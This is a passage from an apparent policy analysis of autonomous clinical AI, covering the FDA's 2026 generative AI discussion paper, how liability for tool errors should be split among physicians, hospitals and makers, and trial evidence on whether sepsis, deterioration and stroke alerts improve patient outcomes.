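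Staged review has an advantage over a single decision to trust the software, because physicians check the most when they know least about how it behaves, and the early cases give the state evidence about whether to continue. But the number of patients alone is a crude basis for moving to the next stage. Five hundred cases with no corrections should not lead to the same third stage as five hundred with forty, so a sensible agreement would also set an error rate above which physicians resume full review. And if physicians look only at the prescriptions the software issues, they won't learn about patients it wrongly turned away.

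An emergency department would have to change the first stage. A patient with a blocked artery in the brain can't wait a day for a physician's approval, as an acne patient can, so requiring prior approval would harm the patients the faster system is meant to help. The hospital could instead run a silent trial, then let the software take one reversible step, with a doctor reviewing every case within the hour.

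### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, issued on 18 August 2026, raises a similar possibility for the whole country. It concerns devices that use generative AI, models that produce new text or images and can respond to almost any input. It is a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public, not draft or final guidance, and it proposes no change in policy. The FDA leaves open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes.

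The FDA's discussion paper places each function of a device on two axes: what the function does, and how severe the consequences of relying on a wrong output could be. Functions at the low end of the first axis give information without pointing to any action, such as a heart disease risk score. Functions at the next level direct someone to act, for instance by telling a patient to seek emergency care. Those further along act under a clinician's supervision, and those at the far end act with full autonomy. The second axis runs from limited to severe consequences. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives several of the agency's examples.

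| | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software informs or advises | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain; how to adjust background insulin |
| Software acts alone | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for clot-dissolving treatment of a stroke |

The FDA judges how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction doesn't make it less directive. A conversation can begin with general information and end with advice to act, so the agency would assess realistic conversations as a whole.

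This view matters most in the bottom right of the table. Minutes count in a stroke, yet having a system start clot-dissolving treatment on its own is among the riskiest things on the FDA's grid, because the drug can kill a patient whose stroke is a bleed. The axes measure only the harm from a wrong output, not the harm from waiting for a correct one. In the terms of the inequality, they capture *H* and give some information about *c*, but they leave out *t* and *d*. The agency does count sending too many people to emergency care as an error, as well as sending too few, but both are errors in the output. A regulator would need a separate estimate of the harm from delay to decide whether an autonomous stroke system was worth its risk.

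The FDA would decide how much evidence a maker needs based on the device's place on the grid, but it hasn't said how much each place would require. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA also hasn't said how the grid relates to the three existing classes of medical device. Covington expects formal policy to take months or years.

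#### Examining software like a doctor

The FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach to deciding whether a device is good enough to sell. Examiners test a medical student on a range of knowledge and skills, watch her work under supervision, and infer that she can cope with cases she wasn't tested on. The FDA would assess software similarly, in two steps.

The maker would first test the device on large sets of cases, without patients. The FDA lists ten things to test, including whether the device detects an emergency in time, flags uncertain answers, keeps to its intended task when a user tries to make it do something else, and calculates doses correctly for a patient's weight and kidney function. Testers would also rephrase questions to see whether the answers change. They would test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, because the underlying model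 may behave differently inside the product than on its own.

The maker would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. The options range from old patient records and silent trials, through tests with actors as patients and clinicians' judgments of real cases, to prospective studies, which follow patients forward in time. Riskier devices would need more demanding tests, and the FDA suggests that not every device would need a prospective study.

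The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and AI developers, objects to the word "competency". In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it asks for tests of the particular tasks a device will perform, so that a good score doesn't imply a general, human-like ability. This criticism is fair, and it comes from an organisation that wants lighter regulation. The accepted autonomous devices are each trusted with one task, and a defibrillator's record of reading heart rhythms is no evidence that a device can manage insulin.

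Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised a generative device. A spokesperson for the health department told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet done so. Innolitics cites UpDoc, a product cleared in December 2025 that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The two may differ on what counts as a generative device, since Innolitics describes UpDoc as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol. That design resembles the older autonomous devices, because the language model is used only to converse with the patient and the protocol determines the action.

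#### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after it

The FDA's most consequential question is whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the maker monitors the device more closely once it is on sale. The maker might, for example, repeat the original tests at intervals or pay independent clinicians to review a sample of real outputs. This would apply Utah's approach nationally, but a new device could reach many more than 500 patients before anyone noticed a problem.

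Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain FDA clearance, has lobbied for this trade since 2024. It argues that a study before sale measures one version of the software on one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted and continues when the software changes. The point about software changes is strong for generative devices. The company that supplies the underlying model may update it without the device maker's involvement, and the data from five hundred reviewed patients would then describe an older version.

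The argument is weaker for the first patients. Monitoring finds a failure only after the device has acted, so some people suffer harm that an earlier study might have prevented. This hardly matters for acne cream, but it matters a great deal when an error is severe and irreversible. Even if reviewers check a random 5% of cases and recognise every error they see, the device will have made 20 errors, on average, by the time they find one.

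The FDA may also be less willing than the paper suggests to accept data gathered after sale. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that earlier FDA guidance already allowed such data to fill some gaps in the evidence, but that in her firm's experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. She adds that the ideas for controls after sale may require new legal powers. Without them, the FDA would be accepting less evidence before sale with no way to compel monitoring or withdraw a device quickly.

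### What the comments asked for

The agency received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The commenters disagree about who should do the monitoring and how much to trust the AI.

Business groups mostly accept the two axes but want them made more precise. The Chamber asks for objective criteria and worked examples because two companies could now place similar devices at different points. It also warns against sharp boundaries, which would encourage makers to design around a category instead of reducing the risk. It opposes treating a function as riskier merely because patients use it. The FDA had raised that possibility because patients may be less able than clinicians to tell when an output is wrong. The Chamber would look at what happens between the output and the treatment, including how urgent the case is and whether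 a qualified person reviews the output. That would make delay one of several factors in the framework.

Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that hospital and doctors' groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices, because the makers are best placed to evaluate them. The American Hospital Association took a similar position on monitoring in December 2025, in reply to an earlier FDA request about AI devices in general. It suggested that the FDA could require makers to do anything from periodic retesting to continuous surveillance, depending on the device's risk.

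The American Medical Association, which represents doctors, went further at its annual meeting in June 2026, adopting the principle that AI should assist physicians and should not be "an autonomous decision-maker". Read literally, this would rule out much of what Utah is doing. It also seems to conflict with the use of automated defibrillators, so the association presumably has broader clinical judgements in mind.

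Patient advocates and ethicists have welcomed the attention to monitoring. Kellie Owens, who teaches medical ethics at New York University, told MedTech Dive that current standards are too loose. She thinks vendors are responsible for keeping their products working well, and says that in her experience they don't always do so. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic illnesses, wants more oversight of chatbots that people use for health advice, whether or not companies market them for that purpose.

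The replies to the FDA's 2025 request show why the proposed trade could fail. MedTech Dive reported that patients asked for stronger reporting after sale, while device companies opposed new requirements and wanted the agency to rely on its existing rules. The companies have good commercial reasons to want both a lighter study before sale and light monitoring afterwards. But the argument for letting tested systems act alone supports a lighter study only if the companies accept much heavier monitoring in return.

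### Common cases and rare ones

The most serious objection to this view is that a system can do very well on ordinary patients and fail badly on an unusual one. Ordinary testing may not rule out such failures in generative devices. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA as saying that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for the usual tests to be practical.

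A clean record is weak evidence that a system is safe. If a system makes a serious error in a fraction *e* of cases, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit on the error rate of roughly 3/*n*. The figures in the table rest on the optimistic assumption that reviewers recognise every error.

| Cases reviewed without an error | Highest error rate still plausible, at 95% confidence | Chance that a one-in-1,000 error would have appeared |
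|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 22% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

A problem that affects one patient in a thousand has a 61% chance of never appearing in the first 500 cases physicians review, so Nolla's software could have a perfect record by then and still have the problem. That risk is probably acceptable for acne cream, but it would not be for clot-dissolving drugs, and few hospitals see enough strokes to collect 3,000 reviewed cases quickly.

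Supporters can reply that testers don't have to wait for rare cases, because they can collect them from many hospitals and run the system on hundreds of unusual strokes in an afternoon. This is much better than relying on chance, and a good reason for makers to share test sets. But such testing covers only dangers that somebody has thought of. A doctor who has never seen a condition may still notice that something about the patient doesn't fit, whereas software may treat the patient as a normal case with high confidence.

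Doctors also see few rare cases, and they miss many of them. A fair test would compare the model with the person who would otherwise have acted, who at night may be a tired junior doctor. But while doctors tend to make different mistakes from one another, a model makes the same mistake in every hospital that has installed it. If someone finds the error, a correction can also reach all of those hospitals.

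The best protection is for a system to decline cases it can't handle, as IDx-DR and COMPOSER do. This helps only if someone else can take the patient, which is a problem for the argument that autonomous systems should serve people who have no doctor. A defibrillator can keep a patient alive until an ambulance crew arrives, and a prescribing system for a town without a clinic needs similar backup, even if that is only a physician available by phone.

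## The view that makers and hospitals should answer for the tool's errors

On the third view, the company that made the tool or the hospital that installed it should usually answer for an error that hurts a patient, because they had the best chance of preventing it. This applies whether a doctor approves each recommendation or the software acts alone. A clinician with two minutes for a patient can't inspect the model's training data, and probably won't notice that laboratory results have stopped reaching the software.

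Some errors become visible only when many patients are compared. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines software that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted each patient's future medical costs and treated high costs as a sign of poor health. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, it underestimated their needs. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. A doctor looking at one patient's score would have seen nothing wrong, but the developers chose what to predict and could have compared scores with health across thousands of patients, as the researchers later did.

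The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the general argument in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose a tool ranks two million patients a year across all its hospitals. If doctors spent a minute per patient checking that every test result had reached the software, it would take them about 33,000 hours a year. It might take the maker a few hundred hours, once, to program the software to show which results are missing.

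Another argument for this view is fairness. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. The operator absorbs the blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

Meanwhile, the people who could have prevented the failure may not know that it was their job. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, calls this an "accountability vacuum", where it is not always clear who must test, monitor and correct a clinical AI system. A court may still hold a doctor liable even if nobody at the hospital has the task of checking that the tool still works. Agyei would assign duties for every stage of a tool's life and add procedures for investigating incidents, informing patients and offering them redress. Like the doctors' proposals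 below, this concerns who ought to answer for errors, and the law in force may differ.

### The American Medical Association's framework

The American Medical Association (AMA) argues that accountability should go to the party best positioned to understand a tool's risks and to prevent or reduce harm, according to *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). On 29 October 2026, the AMA released a framework for clinical AI liability. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the AMA gives distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't have to act as the safeguard between the software and the patient when much of the software's development and installation is outside their control.

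Physicians still have duties under this arrangement. According to Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), an earlier framework by the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society includes clinical judgement and responsible use of technology among these duties. The AMA is warier of duties that a physician can't easily carry out. It opposed a federal rule, first proposed in 2022, on discrimination by clinical algorithms. The final version required physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce such discrimination, which would be difficult for a doctor using the kind of software Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

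The AMA asks developers for explanations that a physician can understand. Under a policy reported by the Hearing Review, an independent party, not the developer, should judge whether a tool's explanations are good enough. Developers also shouldn't be able to use trade secrets to withhold what physicians need to assess the tool.

Muoio (2026) notes in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* that, for health systems, the new framework builds on the AMA's earlier guidance on governing clinical AI. The AMA's governance toolkit has eight steps and begins with deciding who is accountable. The hospital also has to set up procedures for evaluating vendors and monitoring the tools it installs.

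Contracts can undo such a division of responsibility. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover another's losses. If a hospital has agreed to indemnify the maker of a sepsis model and a court orders the maker to pay a patient $2 million, the hospital must reimburse the maker, which then has less reason to fix the model. A clause can also require the maker to cover the hospital's losses, and the AMA presumably has no objection to that.

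### Legal protection, insurance and disclosure

In November the AMA asked for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). Responsibility would fall on the maker or vendor, and possibly on a health system that required the tool, rather than on the physician through a malpractice claim.

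If a maker's instructions tell doctors to verify every input, a doctor who relied on the tool without doing so arguably didn't use it "as intended" and would lose the protection. Makers already have a reason to write such instructions, because the instructions may help their software meet the fourth criterion for avoiding FDA device regulation. A useful law would have to account for whether a doctor could realistically follow the instructions during a shift.

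The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. With insurance, a patient who wins a case against a start-up can collect damages even if the start-up has no money. If insurers charged more for riskier tools, makers would also have a reason to improve them, although insurers probably have few past claims on which to base their prices.

Companies would also have to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Disclosure will probably help a hospital's purchasing committee more than a doctor in the middle of a shift, and it could even count against the doctor. Once a maker has disclosed that its tool works poorly for patients on dialysis, for example, it can argue that the doctor should have known.

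The AMA thinks a hospital, insurer or technology vendor that requires physicians to use a particular product should be responsible if the product causes a harmful error. The association had previously called for liability to match mandatory uses of AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA updates recommendations for medical AI usage*. Its 2019 policy was that an organisation whose mandate prevents others from reducing a risk should bear all the applicable liability.

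Holding makers and hospitals responsible seems fair when the doctor has to follow the tool, but it can be hard to say when that is the case. A hospital may let doctors ignore a triage score as long as they write a justification each time, which few would do on a busy night. Or the software may reorder the queue before any doctor sees it, so the doctor has no chance to refuse the change.

The AMA has an obvious interest in the law, which would protect its members. Some of its allies put more of the responsibility on doctors. One speaker on an AMA panel that Medical Economics covered said physicians "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", but also wanted to require developers to disclose what their tools can and can't do.

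### Replies from hospitals, makers and patients

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor their systems' performance, because the systems are often too opaque for a hospital to find the flaws itself. A maker can reply that it doesn't control the local data, choose the alert threshold or decide how many nurses are on duty. No single threshold for Epic's second sepsis model, for example, would have suited every health system that tested it.

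*Clinical Domain*, a guide for academic medical centres, describes a common pattern in which a hospital relies on the accuracy a vendor reports and later finds that the tool performs worse on that hospital's patients. Makers can cite this as a reason for hospitals to run their own tests, and hospitals can cite it as a reason not to trust makers' figures.

Sometimes the maker and the hospital are both responsible for a problem. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020; also discussed by Agyei) describes the use of Google's software for detecting diabetic eye disease at clinics in Thailand. Nurses often had to photograph patients' eyes in rooms that were not dark enough, and the software rejected 21% of 1,838 images as unsuitable. Google could have found the problem earlier by testing in ordinary clinics, but only the clinics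 could darken the rooms.

Makers and hospitals may each leave the monitoring to the other. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, has urged the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. If makers don't have to monitor and hospitals say they can't, a fault may persist until it injures enough patients for somebody to notice.

Patients, by contrast, worry that protecting physicians could leave them with nobody to sue. In an Alabama case that Bettelheim describes, the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. If a new law protected the doctor and a similar licence still protected the developer, an injured patient might get nothing. Legislators who want to protect physicians should therefore make somebody else answerable at the same time.

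Even then, the patient's case might be harder to prove. Martin Hilbert, who studies algorithms and society at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that it is difficult to prove fault inside an opaque model or to divide responsibility when several companies built it. One solution would be to let the patient claim against the hospital, and leave the hospital and the makers to split the cost.

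Legal protection might also make doctors less careful. This matters mainly when they have the time and information to catch the tool's errors. A legislature could limit the protection to errors that a reasonably competent doctor would have missed, but this is close to the standard of care that courts already apply in negligence claims. Many of the protected doctors would have won in court anyway, so the main benefit to them might be avoiding the lawsuit.

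### Who controls an agent

Responsibility is harder to divide for AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, such as reading a chart, ordering a test and messaging the patient. Brian Anderson runs the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include health systems and technology companies. Tanner reports that Anderson described a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control these agents and answer for them.

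Anderson said that in most US states, the healthcare provider is liable if a patient is harmed while the provider is using an AI tool. Hospitals are therefore wary of using agents for high-risk work. They worry that an agent could act outside their protected systems and expose private health information, and clinicians may not know why it made a decision.

The AI company and the hospital probably each want more control than responsibility. The company can change the underlying model and may see similar failures at many hospitals, while the hospital decides which records the agent can open and which orders it can place. A sensible contract would match responsibility to these powers. The company would answer if an update made the agent's dose calculations unreliable, and the hospital would answer if it let the agent order drugs that the company had said the agent couldn't handle. They would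 need a log of which model version acted and what permissions it had, since otherwise each could blame the other.

Anderson thinks technology companies may start to accept some liability, especially for semi-autonomous uses. He points out that Utah is considering shared liability and that Doctronic has malpractice insurance for its prescription renewals. But one company's insurance for routine renewals is weak evidence of what the largest AI companies would accept in an emergency department.

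### A test result that never arrived

The AMA worries that software could make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, and that the physician may be unable to verify it. Bettelheim reports that legal and medical experts have also warned that triage software could misjudge how ill a patient is without the doctor knowing.

Suppose a hospital requires its emergency staff to use software that ranks waiting patients by urgency. The hospital then updates its laboratory system, which starts sending blood lactate results under a new code. A high lactate level is a warning sign in sepsis, but the ranking software doesn't recognise the new code and treats every patient's lactate as normal.

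On Friday night a 62-year-old man arrives with stomach pain and a slight fever. His lactate is high enough that he should be near the top of the list, but the software ranks him fifteenth of nineteen. The doctor sees nothing odd about the list and starts with the first patient. The man waits three hours and goes into shock.

| Party | What it could have known by Friday night | What it could have done |
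|---|---|---|
| Doctor | The man's lactate level, but only by opening his chart | Looked through the charts of patients low on the list |
| Hospital | That it had changed the laboratory system, and that no lactate results had reached the software since Tuesday | Tested the connection, set an alarm for missing results, or had nurses rank patients themselves |
| Maker | That results sometimes fail to arrive, and that its software treats a missing result as normal | Shown "lactate not received" beside the rank, or given no rank |

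The doctor could have done the least to prevent the harm, because opening all nineteen charts at two minutes each would have taken 38 minutes while the sickest patients waited. The hospital had three days to notice that a steady flow of results had stopped. The maker could have prevented the harm even if the hospital had noticed nothing, because it decided how the software would handle missing results.

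Small changes to the facts would shift the responsibility. If the screen had shown "lactate not received" in red and the doctor had ignored it, the doctor would bear more of it. If the maker had told the hospital to test the connection after every laboratory update, the hospital would bear more. If another hospital had reported the same fault a month earlier and the maker had done nothing, the maker would bear most of it. The laboratory system's supplier might also bear some if it changed the code without warning anyone.

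Under the AMA's November policy, the doctor would probably be protected and the hospital would answer for having required the tool. How the hospital and the maker should divide the cost is less obvious, since either could have prevented the harm on its own.

### How this fits with the other two views

Someone can hold this view and still want a clinician to judge every recommendation. The AMA does, and its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop". Critics could fairly ask why doctors should keep the authority without the liability. The two positions are consistent if doctors answer for what they could see and judge, while makers and hospitals answer for what was hidden from the doctors. The doctor in the example would then answer for ignoring a red warning, but not for a gap that the screen didn't show. This view rules out treating a doctor's approval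 as proof that the doctor alone is responsible.

The view is also compatible with letting tested systems act alone, since somebody other than a clinician must then answer for each case. The AMA said in its 2019 policy that developers of autonomous systems should accept liability for their failures and insure against it, and the maker of IDx-DR carries malpractice insurance. The view conflicts with that of makers who want their systems to act alone but would leave hospitals to monitor them and pay for the errors.

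Making hospitals answer for a tool's errors could slow down urgent care. If a hospital has to pay when the software is wrong, but not when a patient deteriorates while waiting for staff to check the software's output, it has a reason to add checks even where they do more harm than good. To avoid this, the hospital would also have to answer for dangerous delays.

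## Do faster warnings improve patients' outcomes?

A faster warning improves a patient's outcome only if several things happen in sequence. The model has to detect the illness, and the warning has to reach someone who can act on it. That person then has to treat the patient sooner than they would have without the warning, and the earlier treatment has to help.

Researchers measure accuracy, time to alert, time to treatment and patients' outcomes separately, and readers easily mistake one measure for another. Accuracy is how well a model separates patients who have a condition from those who don't. Time to alert is how soon the warning appears, and time to treatment is how long the patient waits for the drug or procedure. The outcomes patients care about are death and disability.

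Most studies don't follow a warning through to the patient's outcome. Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues (2025), in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning models for emergency departments. Many of the models gave a warning two to four hours before clinicians recognised sepsis, but most of the studies ran the model on old records. Doctors never saw the warnings in those studies, so the results can't show what they would have done with the extra time.

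Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, looked for studies in which clinicians treating adult medical patients received an AI's output in time to use it. They screened 438 records and found nine such studies. Care usually became faster or more thorough. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but only one of the four had assigned patients at random.

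### What the TREWS study compared

The best-known result on deaths comes from the sepsis system TREWS, which monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Clinicians answered about half of its alerts within an hour. Adams and colleagues (2022) analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it had flagged before anyone started antibiotics. After adjustment, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

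Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so the study compares quick responses with slow ones and has no group of patients treated without the software. Doctors may also respond faster to easier cases. Suppose that 1,000 patients have clear-cut sepsis and 10% of them die, while another 1,000 have a confusing illness and 20% of them die. If doctors confirm alerts more often in the clear-cut cases, patients with confirmed alerts will die less often, even if confirming an alert makes no difference to anyone's survival.

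| | Confirmed within three hours | Not confirmed in time |
|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut cases | 800 patients, 80 deaths | 200 patients, 20 deaths |
| Confusing cases | 400 patients, 80 deaths | 600 patients, 120 deaths |
| All | 1,200 patients, 160 deaths (13.3%) | 800 patients, 140 deaths (17.5%) |

Prompt confirmation appears to cut mortality by 4.2 points even though it had no effect. Statistical adjustment can remove this kind of bias only if the record contains its cause, and records mostly omit how puzzling a patient looked or how many others the doctor was treating at the time. The bias could also make prompt confirmation look less effective than it is, since doctors may respond fastest to the sickest patients. Taj and colleagues rate the study at serious risk of bias for this reason.

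Al-Juhani and colleagues also cite evidence that time to antibiotics fell by about 1.8 hours when clinicians dealt with the alerts promptly. This is nearly true by definition, because a doctor who has just confirmed sepsis is usually about to order antibiotics.

Other writers tend to leave out these qualifications when they cite the study. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, calls it a "prospective multisite trial" that showed reduced mortality. The study was prospective and covered several sites, but the researchers didn't assign any patients to go without the alert.

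The evaluation of COMPOSER, the San Diego model, compared patients with sepsis before and after two emergency departments switched the model on, 6,217 patients in all. Mortality was 1.9 percentage points lower than a statistical forecast based on the earlier period, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 3.5. That difference would also include the effect of anything else that improved at the same time. Patients received antibiotics sooner only when the nurse promised to notify a doctor, so any benefit probably depended on that step.

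### Trials that randomised the sepsis alert

A hospital can find out what an alert does by silencing it for some patients at random. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) did this at one US emergency department, using Epic's original sepsis model. Of the 598 patients with sepsis in their analysis, 285 had alerts that clinicians could see. For the other 313, the software only recorded when it would have alerted, according to ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Over the next 28 days, patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group.

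This is good evidence that a warning can bring treatment forward. But the same alert sent an automatic message to a pharmacist, so the trial can't separate the value of the prediction from the value of having a pharmacist start work on the drug. Days alive and out of hospital combines survival with length of stay, so a gain of 1.6 days doesn't necessarily mean fewer patients died.

Kijpaisalratana and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned whole shifts at a Thai emergency department to use either a machine-learning alert, shown on a shared staff screen, or a conventional rule-based alert. Of the 574 patients with sepsis, 256 came in on shifts with the new alert and 318 on the others. On shifts with the new alert, 68.4% of these patients received antibiotics within an hour of triage, compared with 60.1% on the other shifts, and 94.5% received them within three hours, compared with 89.0%. The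 median time was only four minutes shorter, at 46 minutes instead of 50. The new alert seems to have helped mainly patients who would otherwise have waited longest and to have made little difference to the typical patient.

The study in Thailand compared two kinds of alert, so its result shows what a better model adds to an older one. Having any alert at all might have a larger effect. The department was also already fast, with a median time of 50 minutes, so it had much less time to save than in Tarabichi's trial, where the figure was three hours.

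*Clinical Decision Support for Septic Shock in the Emergency Department* (2025) describes a trial that found no benefit from software designed to identify children who were not yet in shock but were at high risk of it. Four children's emergency departments started without the software and switched it on one after another in random order (a stepped-wedge design). Among 200,354 visits, 1,331 involved suspected sepsis and met the entry criteria. With the software on, 39.0% of 979 children received antibiotics and a rapid dose of fluid within an hour of suspicion, compared with 38.9% of 352 children with it off. The trial also found no reduction in the time to antibiotics or the rate of shock.

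The clock for the main measure started when somebody suspected sepsis, so an alert that made staff suspect it earlier might not have changed the figure, though it should still have prevented some cases of shock. The trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction (the 95% interval for the odds ratio was 0.61 to 1.88). Staff nevertheless found the alerts valuable and unobtrusive, and the departments were still using them six months later, so a hospital that judged the tool by its popularity would have considered it a success.

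One large randomised trial, SCREEN, did find fewer deaths with a sepsis alert that used no machine learning. The alert relied on qSOFA, a score that gives one point each for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. The trial covered about 60,000 patients in five hospitals and used a stepped-wedge design, in which wards switched to visible alerts in stages. Wards that had not yet switched had the same alerts running out of sight, according to Critical Care Reviews. With the alerts visible, the adjusted relative risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 0.85.

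The Thai model was clearly more accurate than qSOFA, so this result suggests that better prediction doesn't necessarily save more lives. The difference in setting is a likely explanation. Ward staff see each patient less often than emergency staff do, so a crude reminder to check on a patient may help more on a ward than a more accurate one does in an emergency department, where staff are already checking.

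*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and, like SCREEN, found lower mortality with sepsis alerts (relative risk of death 0.81). Pooling reduces random error, but it doesn't remove a bias that many of the studies share. For example, sepsis care may have been improving for other reasons during the years when hospitals were installing alerts.

### Predicting collapse on the ward

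Other tools predict whether a ward patient will deteriorate from any cause. Escobar and colleagues (2020) studied one at 19 US hospitals that started using it at different times. Nurses at a remote centre reviewed the scores every hour and called the hospital's rapid response team, which goes to patients who are getting worse. The analysis covered 43,949 hospital stays in which a patient's score crossed the alert threshold. Mortality within 30 days was 16% lower, in relative terms, at hospitals where the programme was running. Those hospitals gained staff as well as software, so we can't tell from the study which of them helped.

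Kim, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software without the extra staff. Three South Korean hospitals that had no rapid response team introduced a program called DeepCARS at different times. The program uses four routine vital signs to estimate the risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours. When the score reaches 90, it alerts nurses and doctors, who could respond as they saw fit. The study compared 93,828 admissions after the introduction with 70,933 before it. After adjustment, cardiac arrests on the wards were 21% less frequent and hospital deaths were 15% less frequent.

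If the alerts saved lives by prompting earlier treatment, treatment should have followed them more quickly once staff could see them. To check this, Kim and colleagues worked out when the software would have alerted for patients in the earlier period. On average, critical care began 16.3 hours sooner after an alert in the later period, and doctors stepped up antibiotics 2.6 hours sooner, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.066 and p = 0.523). The confidence interval for antibiotics runs from about eleven hours sooner to five hours later. The median wait for critical care fell by only about two hours, so a few very long delays probably account for much of the 16.3-hour difference.

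Converting the study's raw counts to rates makes the doubt about the mechanism stronger.

| Per 100,000 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patient reached the alert threshold | 1,888 | 1,322 |
| Cardiac arrest on the ward | 144 | 115 |
| Arrest that ended in death, coma or severe disability | 89 | 91 |
| Death in hospital from any cause | 1,265 | 1,048 |

Cardiac arrests with poor outcomes were as common as before. The whole reduction was in arrests that patients survived in good condition, so fewer arrests can hardly explain 217 fewer deaths. Kim and colleagues suggest that the software prevented the more reversible cases, which is possible. But to account for the entire drop in deaths, the alerts would have had to save about one in six of the patients they flagged.

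The number of patients who reached the threshold also fell by nearly a third. The alerts themselves can't explain this, because they fire only after a patient reaches the threshold. Nurses who watched a score climb may have acted before it reached 90, but it seems more likely that something else was changing too. A national dispute disrupted Korean hospitals in 2024 and overlapped with almost all of the later period at one of the three sites. When the researchers matched patients by hospital and year, the fall in deaths remained but the fall in arrests was no longer statistically significant. Four of the nine authors work for the company that makes the software.

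Gallo and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, between patients whose deterioration scores fell just above and just below a set threshold. As *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* explains, a score above the threshold led to an alert and a short meeting between the nurse and the doctor. Patients just above and just below the threshold are nearly identical, so any difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert and the meeting. The share of patients who needed an escalation of care was 10.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold. The finding applies only to patients near the threshold, and the software again came with a change in what people did.

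In Taj and colleagues' review, only one randomised trial had fewer deaths as its main result. Lin and colleagues (2024) assigned 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan to either usual care or a model that read their heart tracings and warned the doctor if they were at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group died, compared with 4.3% of those in usual care. The benefit was mostly among patients with high-risk tracings, as one would expect if the warnings caused it. A similar Taiwanese trial with 13,631 patients used tracings to find weak hearts. Doctors diagnosed more of them, but mortality at 30 days was unchanged.

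### Eleven minutes in stroke care

Large-vessel stroke is a condition where faster warnings should help. The scan shows the blockage, and there is an effective treatment, thrombectomy, in which a specialist threads a tube up from the groin and removes the clot. The treatment works less well the longer it is delayed.

*Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports a stepped-wedge trial of Viz.ai's software at four Houston hospitals. The hospitals started using the software at different times, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. The software analysed each scan and sent an alert to the stroke team's phones, on average within five minutes. The analysis covered 243 thrombectomy patients, 140 treated before the alerts were in regular use and 103 afterwards.

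| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival to clot-dissolving drug (median) | 30 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Start of scan to start of thrombectomy (median) | 85 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Arrival to start of thrombectomy (median) | 100 minutes | 88 minutes |
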